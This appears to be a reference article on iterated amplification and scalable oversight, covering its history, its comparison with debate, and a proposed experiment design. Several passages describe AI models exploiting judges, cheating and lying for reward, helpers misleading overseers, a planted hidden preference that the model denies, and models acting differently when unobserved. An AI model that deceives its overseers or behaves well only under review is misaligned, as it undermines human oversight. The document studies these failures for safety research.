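Irving describes debate and amplification as two shortcuts for evaluating the same enormous tree of small human judgements, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of small claim, neither method will correct them. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for both, because both rely on a large tree when only a small part of it has been checked.

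A debater, however, is rewarded for winning, so training makes it more persuasive whether or not it is right. A helper in iterated amplification only learns to answer the subquestion, and if it learns by imitation, nothing rewards it for misleading the overseer. Wells's debaters exploited their judge, but this is not direct evidence against iterated amplification that uses imitation. It is more relevant to distillation by reward, where a judge that makes mistakes also scores the model.

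The sandwiching trial, in which the assistant simply answered people's questions, is the closest match to the amplification step. Its result for people working with a model applies fairly well to amplification, and so does the concern about overconfidence.

Debate's main safeguard is an opponent who looks for a debater's mistakes, but in iterated amplification nobody looks for the helpers' mistakes unless the overseer asks. If the helpers had acquired a harmful aim, the overseer would be like a judge in a consultancy, who hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. The overseer could ask another copy of the helper for criticism, as in the critique experiments, but that copy would probably have the same aim.

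Iterated amplification has one advantage over debate. A dishonest debater chooses a confusing split on purpose, but an overseer would do so only by accident, because they don't know which subquestions the model can answer. The overseer can also ask the model the whole question directly and compare that answer with the combined one. In the prime number example, the two would disagree, which would be a useful warning. But the combined answer is supposed to be better than the direct one, so on hard questions the two should often disagree even when nothing has gone wrong.

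## Why the complete method has seen so little testing

A complete test of iterated amplification would need a person who decides how to split the questions, several rounds of distillation, and a task that this person could not do or judge alone. The best-known experiments each had some of these and lacked others:

| Experiment | Did a person split the questions? | Rounds of distillation | Was the task beyond the overseer? |
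|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's puzzles, 2018 | No, a program did | Many, in one continuous process | Yes |
| Ought's question trees and claim trees, 2018 to 2020 | Yes | None | Only because of limits on time or reading |
| OpenAI's book summaries, 2021 | No, people wrote and compared summaries | The model learned single steps, never the whole task | No, given 12 hours to read the book |
| Anthropic's sandwiching trial, 2022 | Some participants chose to | None | Partly, since people alone got about half the answers right |
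| Deep Cogito's models, 2025 | Not described | An unpublished number | Not described |

Among experiments with real people and ordinary language, the book summaries came closest to testing the complete method. The puzzle experiment included the whole loop but no people. An AI company may have run a full test without publishing it.

The people involved have explained some of this themselves. Other explanations, such as the cost of human work, are inferences from what happened.

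### The people who might have run it

At first the models weren't good enough. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei in 2018, described the early period in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes for splitting up reasoning in language. That summer Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried to train a language model on human feedback, but it didn't work. Ought gave a similar reason in 2019 for using people in place of models. A complete test on ordinary language was probably out of reach until about 2020, so the main question is why there has been so little testing since then.

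Few people were available to test the complete method. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites an estimate that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. The number had grown sixfold by 2025. In a field that small, a line of research can stop because a few people change jobs.

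Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, has since moved on to other work. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. His main job now is leading the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. These moves don't show that he had lost faith in iterated amplification. A researcher might turn to theory because the experiments look hopeless, or because other people seem able to run them.

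Ought has explained its move in more detail. After its experiments on evaluating arguments, it built forecasting software and found that the hard part of many forecasts was the research and reasoning behind them. This led it to build Elicit, a research assistant, which had about 10,000 monthly users by August 2022. Team members said that month that their approach depended on reasoning steps that people endorse, and that such work is hard to do without users who care about good reasoning and have real problems to solve. They also said they liked building things and learned faster that way.

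By then Ought wanted to use decomposition differently, to build large systems from small models whose jobs people could understand and check, and to rely less on training a whole system on its final results. The distillation step of iterated amplification is roughly the kind of training Ought hoped to reduce, because a model that gives the whole answer at once has no visible parts to check. So Ought's work on Elicit continued factored cognition but had moved away from the complete method, for a reason that concerned safety as well as products.

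When asked in 2022 whether anyone else was still studying factored cognition, a member of Ought's team wasn't sure. The team named several interested people, including Sam Bowman at New York University, who led the sandwiching trial published later that year. But in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes his main agenda as debate between AI models with a human moderator. He traces this agenda largely to the 2018 debate proposal.

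### What human overseers would cost

Cost is a plausible reason, though the evidence for it is indirect. Suppose a real task needed 100,000 splitting steps, about four times as many as the most demanding 2018 puzzle, and each step took a person ten minutes. The work would take about 16,700 hours and cost about $500,000 at $30 an hour.

A university group could hardly afford this, so cost may well have kept small groups from trying. But large AI companies could afford it, so cost doesn't explain why they didn't try. OpenAI's book project used about as many pieces of human feedback as this would need, and even Deep Cogito spent nearly seven times as much on its eight models as the hypothetical overseers would cost.

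The delays may have discouraged testing more than the wages did. A company can collect many ordinary ratings at once. In iterated amplification, the overseer has to respond to the current model's replies, which change every round, so much of the human work has to wait for the previous round of training. If a round took six weeks, six rounds would take most of a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model it started with.

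Irving also thinks the training methods that work for alignment may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. For example, he says laboratories might accept a slowdown of two to ten times during a temporary pause in development, but would find it hard to accept in an all-out race. He wasn't talking about iterated amplification in particular, but competition would put the same pressure on a method that needs people in every round.

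### While people could still judge the answers

The standard way to train assistants after 2020 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent and OpenAI also used for its book summaries. It works as long as people can tell which answer is better. They mostly can when a chatbot drafts emails or explains photosynthesis, so a company selling one had little reason to give its raters a team of helpers.

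Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supports part of this explanation. According to Transformer, he conceded in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet. If he is right, the problem that iterated amplification is meant to solve had barely begun to appear in ordinary products.

Some researchers also thought ordinary training would go further than Christiano expected. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper and now runs Anthropic. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought ordinary training might be enough, because a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it was scaled up.

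Irving trusts such generalisation less, partly because of a project at DeepMind around 2022. His team's model, Sparrow, answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horribly racist poems. People could see without a helper that the poems were bad, and the team could fix the problem with more training. The worry is about new kinds of work in which people can't see what has gone wrong.

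According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his Hinton Lectures, Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. Penalising this sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. In the first lecture, he calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

This suggests that human feedback was good enough for selling chatbots but won't be good enough for much longer. Iterated amplification might not have done better, though. A model that has learned to pursue high scores from a person would presumably also pursue them from a person with ten helpers, so the problem Christiano describes could also arise in the version that distils by reward. An experiment could have compared the two methods while models were still weak enough for people to catch the cheating.

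### Research follows the benchmarks

Without an answer key, a team could spend a year on a complete test and have no score to report. Anthropic's 2026 work on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out safety research, shows how strongly the need for a score can influence research.

Before these studies, in 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team has since disbanded, but Leike still thinks it is much easier to build an AI that people can trust to do alignment research than to align a superhuman system directly. Such an AI would work out how to supervise stronger systems, so human researchers have less reason to test every existing proposal themselves.

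In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They chose such faults partly because public benchmarks can measure them, and they contrast this with work that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. They also considered the choice safer, because an automated researcher's errors can pass unnoticed when only flawed human judgement could catch them, whereas here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

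For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a fix had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the original model scores 40 out of a possible 100 and the trained model scores 70, the fix has closed half of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed on each. A fix that closes 60 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks gets 0.6. A fix that closes 90 per cent on two and nothing on the third has the same ordinary average but gets 0, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0.

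Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours to contribute ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it somewhat. But the best methods also helped on larger models and on a benchmark the agents never saw, so most of the improvement was probably real.

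Researchers have no such loop when they apply iterated amplification to a task like planning a city's transit system. They can't use the formula without knowing the optimum, and nobody knows what a perfect transit plan would score. Each attempt would also take far longer. If one complete run with human overseers took three months, a single team would need more than 37 years to complete 150.

Researchers have found a way to measure one kind of scalable oversight, called weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supplies the training signal for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for the people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented an experiment of this kind as work on scalable oversight. In the experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train the stronger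 model.

The Decoder explains that the score, called performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student could get 90 per cent at its full ability, and the trained student gets 81 per cent, the score is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. The experimenters can calculate the score only because they know the right answers and what the student could do with proper training.

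Weak-to-strong training has the same purpose as iterated amplification but omits its most awkward parts. The student is meant to do better than its teacher's mistakes would suggest. The teacher works without helpers and doesn't split up questions, and no person takes part. This makes the experiment fast and easy to score, but it can't show whether people can decompose a hard question or whether a model keeps their aims. A good score also may not carry over to real use. According to The Decoder, the agents beat human researchers on the task, but the results disappeared in production.

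Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Starting with the problems that have benchmarks is a sensible response and has produced useful fixes, but it also means that automation may widen the gap. If agents can try 150 ways of reducing sycophancy in a few days, while a complete test of iterated amplification still takes people most of a year, the method will look less and less attractive as a project, whether or not it would work.

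Irving sees a similar imbalance between making models more capable and making them safe. During the development of AlphaGo, he says, one version reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself and its predecessors, then lost badly to a human player. The developers saw the problem and fixed it. Failures of capability are usually noticeable like this because the model performs poorly, but developers might discover a fault in a model's aims only after giving it real power.

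### Parts of the method under other names

Many laboratories continued to work on oversight, but mostly on methods they could test one piece at a time. Debate, for example, has much the same goal as iterated amplification. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy, which people can't grade well if they don't understand its implications. In a debate experiment, a researcher can take an existing model, a judge and a question with a known answer, and have a result the same day. Critique experiments are just as quick. Researchers could also test the amplification step this way, and the sandwiching trial more or less did, but the complete method depends on what happens over several rounds of training.

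A version of the loop has become ordinary practice. Irving gives a simplified description of modern training: ask a model to produce data, train on the data and repeat, possibly with thousands of different ways of asking. He also believes, but doesn't know for certain, that companies have models judge answers on tasks that a program can't check. He says all the leading laboratories plan to have models help supervise their own training as the models become more capable.

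This resembles iterated amplification, but with a smaller role for the person. Human standards seem to enter largely through written documents rather than through each decision an overseer makes. Irving describes Anthropic's document as mostly an explanation of good character with a few hard rules, and OpenAI's as a much longer set of rules. For instance, a city could write that its planners should treat outlying districts fairly, and leave the model to decide what this means for the number 14 bus. With a human overseer, a person would have to make that decision during training.

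The developers of these systems may never have thought of them as replacements for iterated amplification. But once a laboratory has models that generate their own training data and judge each other's answers, testing iterated amplification means adding slow human work to a process that already runs without it. Justifying that work would require evidence that it makes the model safer, which only an experiment could provide.

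### Rightly dropped, or neglected?

The case for dropping the method rests on several discouraging findings, none of them decisive. Ought's participants found it hard to split even modest tasks. Small departures from the overseer's aims might compound from round to round. Nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments, and Irving thinks there is a fairly good chance that this problem will affect any form of scalable oversight, including amplification, once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise.

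He also doubts that experiments with current models would reveal it. People can argue for hours and make dozens of connected points, but when models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few steps. Even if a complete test succeeded today, researchers might therefore learn little from it about much stronger systems. Anyone who finds this convincing has a good reason to work on theory first, and Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to do a lot of theoretical work.

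In an August 2026 debate with Irving, written up by the forum user gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, a successful test of iterated amplification would not change much, because institutions would still have to apply the method without a serious mistake.

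Irving told 80,000 Hours that for most of its history the field has done very little work, and only on a couple of approaches. He says no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. Laboratories choose from a huge number of possible methods by keeping whatever improves results on current models, and he worries that they have picked the wrong ones. Even debate, which has received more attention, lacks adequate tests. Irving has separately said he hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments.

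The view that the method was neglected is more convincing, because the main objections to iterated amplification apply just as much to the methods that replaced it. Researchers discovered obfuscated arguments in experiments on debate, and they went on studying debate. Departures can compound in any system that trains repeatedly on its own output, which by Irving's account is how companies now train their models. If these objections justified abandoning iterated amplification without a full test, they would also have justified abandoning debate and current training methods. The practical obstacles are more specific to iterated amplification, since a full test would occupy skilled people for months and might produce no results that could be scored on a benchmark.

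## Experiments that would test the complete method

Experimenters can avoid the scoring problem by giving overseers a task that is too hard for them and keeping the correct answers hidden. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues left testing on complex real-world tasks to future work. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

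### What researchers have proposed

In 2019 Evans and colleagues recommended formal mathematics for testing some aspects of the method, because searching through possible proofs already splits the problem into parts. For their own project they preferred school problems in ordinary language, which are more like science or common-sense reasoning because there is often no obvious rule for splitting them. On an existing set of such problems, a network trained with correct answers had scored 76 per cent on questions like those in its training, but only 50 per cent when the quantities were outside the training range. Amplification might close part of this gap, since a model that splits a large problem into familiar small ones doesn't need training on the large one.

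They also suggested a control in which a second model learns from the same examples of splitting to write out both the split and the answer, but doesn't go through any rounds. If it did as well as the first model, the improvement would be due to the examples rather than the rounds.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wanted to test the human side of such methods first, with people playing the AI's part. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives nine criteria for choosing tasks, mainly with debate in mind. The experimenters must know the right answer, but wrong answers must be plausible. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be a poor topic. And nothing unrelated to the argument should reveal who is lying. In one of their informal games, two debaters argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A judge could identify the liar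 without weighing the arguments by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to lie that fast, though an AI might not.

They worried most about false success, meaning experiments that make a method look sound when it isn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has asked for more experiments of this kind. Its *Cognitive Science* recommends small pilot trials, with people in place of models wherever the models are too weak, and a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. It also proposes testing whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs greatly change its outcome. The institute knows of no earlier work on this. Most of its examples concern debate or human ratings, but a tree of subquestions could be just as sensitive.

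A recent experiment came close to the amplification step. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks, suggested answers to the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The majority vote of three people was right on 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with 62.5 per cent without help.

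However, people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. On questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 21.8 per cent with the subtasks and 36.2 per cent without. On questions that Gemini got right, their accuracy was 11.5 points higher with the subtasks, and overall accuracy rose because there were more of these questions. A model trained on these answers would have its own mistakes confirmed more often than if people had worked alone. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison did not establish that the help caused the difference. Gemini also split the questions into subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions on one set of questions it left nothing for the person to fill in, whereas in a test of iterated amplification the person has to decide what to ask.

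### Whether success or failure would be informative

Ought tended to choose tasks where success would have supported a safety argument, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook the participants hadn't read. Failure on such a task shows little, because defenders can again reply that the trees were too small.

A trial under favourable conditions has the opposite drawback. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the method works and that it doesn't. They expect a hard trial to succeed 30 per cent of the time if the method works and 2 per cent of the time if it doesn't. For an easy trial they expect 95 and 60 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the method works:

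| Trial | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 94% | 42% |
| Easy | 61% | 11% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds generally. A trial that could refute the method should give it every advantage, including practised overseers, plenty of time and a task that divides naturally into subtasks. If the method passes, later trials can use harder conditions.

### A full design

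The following design is this reference's own. Nobody has published or run it, and its numbers are assumptions.

The task is to find which one of five proposed changes breaks a computer program. Each question contains the changes, a program of a few thousand lines, and a description of what the program must do. The experimenters start from programs that have been formally proved correct. A proof checker confirms that four of the changes are harmless, and the experimenters keep an input on which the fifth makes the program fail, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. By comparison, Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with up to 10 per cent wrong labels. On yes-or-no questions, that many errors would make a true difference of 5 points look like 4.

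Neither the overseers nor the model may run the programs or the proof checker, since the tools would then replace the overseer. The team picks programs on which the model alone gets 60 per cent right and people alone do little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Finding such tasks is getting harder. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and kept eight datasets, often rejecting the others because models already did too well on them. With planted faults, the team can make the questions harder until the model struggles.

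The overseers are careful people who can't program, and they practise for ten hours before the trial. They have 20 minutes for each question. Suppose the program draws up bus timetables. An overseer asks one copy of the model to explain change 3 in plain words, and learns that a bus leaving at exactly midnight would now count towards the previous day. The overseer asks a second copy whether any other part of the program counts buses by day, and it names the fare summary. A third copy works through an example, and the totals no longer match. The overseer chooses change 3. The system doesn't show any copy's opinion on the whole question until the overseer has recorded an answer, to discourage overseers from simply agreeing with the model.

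In each of at least three rounds, the overseers answer 3,000 training questions with the current model's help. A second model, like H' in the 2018 experiment, learns from the transcripts to imitate the overseers and produces another 50,000 answers. The main model then trains to give all these answers directly and serves as the helper in the next round. A separate team holds the answer key and reveals the scores only after the last round, because trainers who saw them earlier could adjust the training settings to raise them.

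Four other groups start from the same model and use the same amount of computation:

| Comparison group | Where its training answers come from | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | People choose the better of two answers, without helpers | Whether helpers improve on ordinary human feedback |
| One long chain of reasoning | One copy reasons for as long as a whole composite, with no person involved | Whether the gain needs a person and separate helpers, or only more computation |
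| Debate | People judge between two copies that defend different answers | Whether copies are more useful as helpers or as opponents |
| A single large round | Overseers answer all 9,000 questions with the original model as helper | Whether repeating the loop adds anything |

The experimenters assign people to groups at random and give each group with people the same number of hours.

### What to measure in each round

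Let aₙ be the model's accuracy after n rounds, gₙ the number of points that amplification adds, and k the share of that gain that distillation keeps. Then

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + k·gₙ

If the model starts at 60 per cent and amplification adds 8 points, the composite scores 68 per cent. If distillation keeps three quarters of the gain, the new model scores 66 per cent, so distillation has lost 2 points. What happens next depends on whether the new model's helpers can still improve on it:

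| Gain from amplification | Share kept | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points every round | 3/4 | 66 | 72 | 78 | Rises until few mistakes remain |
| 8 points, then 15 per cent smaller each round | 3/4 | 66 | 71.1 | 75.4 | Approaches 100 |
| 8 points, then half as large each round | 3/4 | 66 | 69 | 70.5 | Approaches 72 |
| 8 points, then nothing | 3/4 | 66 | 66 | 66 | Stalls at 66 |
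| 8 points every round | None | 60 | 60 | 60 | Never improves |
| 8 points every round | −1/4 | 58 | 56 | 54 | Gets worse |

The second row describes a composite that corrects a fifth of whatever the model still gets wrong. In general, if each gain is h times the one before, with h below 1, the total improvement can't exceed k·g₀/(1 − h). If h is 0.5, this limit is 12 points. The share kept can be negative because training sometimes makes a model worse, as happened with SAGE-32B's standard mode on one mathematics test.

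The first four rows are identical after one round, and even three rounds may not distinguish the first two clearly.

To measure accuracy by depth, the experimenters limit some trees to one level of subquestions and let others go to two or three, giving every tree the same total number of calls. They also plant faults whose effects pass through two, four or eight parts of the program. Because they can run the programs, they know the true answers to many subquestions and can find where a tree went wrong. They should separately record the two error rates that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Better subquestions would reduce the first rate, and more practice would reduce the second. Because of Shi's result, they should also report the composite's performance on questions that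 the model alone gets wrong as a separate figure.

The experiment has to test aims separately, because finding a fault involves no value judgement. After each training question, the overseers also say which of the four harmless changes to the timetable program they would accept, and the model trains on these choices too. One change, for example, might save money by dropping the last bus to an outlying district.

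Before the first round, the overseers make similar choices in 400 short cases, each of which fits on a page and needs no helper. They do this first because working with the helpers might change their own views. The model never trains on these cases. After each round, the experimenters compare the model's choices with the recorded ones. If they agree in 85 per cent of cases, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a drift of 2 points per round would be undetectable after one round but would probably show after three.

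### How many questions and people

Suppose the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 65 per cent accuracy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they test the two systems on different questions, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Giving both systems the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because only those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If these are a quarter of the total, about 780 questions are enough.

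But a composite's answers aren't fully independent, since some overseers are better than others. If each overseer handles 20 questions and the correlation between one person's results is 0.05, the number of questions has to rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 1,520. Having 80 overseers answer 20 questions each would be just enough.

Even then, a single round gives only a rough estimate of how much of the gain from amplification distillation keeps. If that gain measured 8 points, its margin of error would be about 3.4 points. The trained models are easier to measure, because they can answer 10,000 test questions without human help. If the new model is 6 points better than the old one, distillation might have kept anything from about half the gain to more than all of it. The total improvement after three rounds would support firmer conclusions.

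More test questions can't correct for luck in training. When Roe and colleagues repeated training from the same sycophantic model with different random choices, sycophancy grew in only half the repeats. Experimenters should therefore run the whole loop from the beginning at least three times.

A well-funded project could afford the wages. Training the groups once and testing the composite four times would take about 13,000 hours, if the single large round reuses the answers from the first ordinary one. At $30 an hour, twice what Shi and colleagues paid, this would cost about $400,000. Two more runs of the amplification group would add about $310,000, and computing would cost extra. UK AISI's Alignment Project awarded grants of £50,000 to £1,000,000 in 2025 and can also provide computing time.

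### Stress tests

If the method works under these conditions, experimenters could then test how easily it breaks by replacing one in 20 of the helpers' replies with a plausible false one, without telling the overseers which. An overseer who asks ten subquestions would get at least one false reply 40 per cent of the time. Most false replies may do little harm, but if the second helper falsely reports that nothing else in the timetable program counts buses by day, the overseer will probably clear change 3.

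The experimenters should therefore run this test twice, once with false replies in random places and once with an opponent who puts them where they do the most damage. A discussion of UK AISI's research agenda describes a similar idea for debate, which assumes that answers are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of queries and has the system report uncertainty whenever errors in the worst places could change the outcome. The same standard would be reasonable here, so an overseer who says "I can't tell" after one suspicious reply should be judged better than one who confidently picks the wrong change.

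For a second test, an independent team trains a copy of the starting model to favour one software supplier's changes and to deny this when asked. The experimenters then run the loop from both this copy and the ordinary model, without telling the overseers which one they are working with. After three rounds, they measure whether the preference has become stronger or weaker and check whether any overseer noticed it. The test should include both reward-based training and imitation for distillation if resources allow, since reward-based training strengthened traits more reliably in Roe's experiment.

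A third test uses questions unlike those in training, such as programs that are ten times as long or in a different programming language. The composite may handle these while the trained model fails. That would mean the model had learned to recognise familiar faults but nothing as general as the overseers' questions. The slow composite could then serve as the fallback that Evans and colleagues suggested, but only if the model's confidence falls on unfamiliar questions, which this test would also show.

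### Results that would count against each claim

The experimenters should publish their criteria before the trial, ideally after a defender and a critic of the method have both accepted them. To test the first claim separately, some extra overseers get helpers' answers to a fixed checklist of subquestions instead of writing the subquestions themselves.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
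| 1. People can split real tasks usefully | Overseers who write their own subquestions beat those with the checklist by less than 5 points |
| 2. The composite does better than one copy | Before any training, the composite beats one long chain of reasoning by less than 5 points |
| 3. Distillation keeps the gain, and rounds add up | After three rounds, the model beats the single large round by less than 5 points |
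| 4. Errors don't grow with depth or rounds | Three-level trees do worse than one-level trees, or helpers get more of the same subquestions wrong in each round |
| 5. The model keeps the overseer's aims | Agreement with the recorded choices falls clearly over three rounds, or the planted preference gets stronger |

"Less than 5 points" has to mean that the whole margin of error lies below 5. An advantage of 3 points, give or take 3.4, would leave the claim undecided. A defender could also object to the threshold, because Christiano and colleagues require only that the helpers give some improvement. But their example was an improvement of 10 per cent, which would be 6 points on a score of 60, so a threshold of 5 is not unreasonable. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 9,600 questions per test.

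The results could also meet one of the first two criteria but not the other. For example, the checklist might do as well as the overseers' own questions, while both do much better than a long chain of reasoning. That would suggest that splitting helps but that people add little to it, which would be a problem for a method that relies on people for its standards.

If the method passed all five but did worse than debate or direct ratings, the results would not refute the claims, though they would give developers good reason to use one of the other methods.

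### What an answer key cannot settle

The method is meant for questions with no answer key, but in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell recommend starting with tasks that experimenters can check and moving gradually towards harder ones that depend on values.

That step could fail even after a perfect result on programs. In the timetable program, every subquestion about what the code does has a definite answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when people split a task that calls for judgement, some of the parts will call for judgement too, and experts may disagree about them. Helpers can establish how many people use the last bus to an outlying district and what it costs, but somebody must still decide whether 12 passengers a night are enough, and smaller subquestions may not make that decision easier. The 400 recorded cases would show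 whether the model copies the overseers' judgement on simple choices, but not whether that judgement would be good on a plan for the whole city.

Irving and Askell expected that findings about which form of debate is more reliable would hold for future systems more often than findings that a particular form is reliable. By the same reasoning, if amplification beat debate on program faults, that would be a modest reason to prefer it for transit plans, but it would not show that amplification could be trusted with them.

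A model might also behave well only because it is being tested. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists as a research problem that models may learn to behave differently in deployment than in training. According to its subtitle, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) is about how reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. This matters for distillation by reward.

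That study gives its models a cue about oversight, and the trial could do the same. In half of the short cases about buses, the instructions would say that nobody will review the model's choice. If the model chose differently in those cases, the experimenters would have found a serious problem. They would learn much less if its choices stayed the same, because a capable model might guess that the sentence was part of the test.

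Records from ordinary use would be better evidence, but there may not be any to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The planted-preference experiment can't replace such records, because the experimenters know what to look for.
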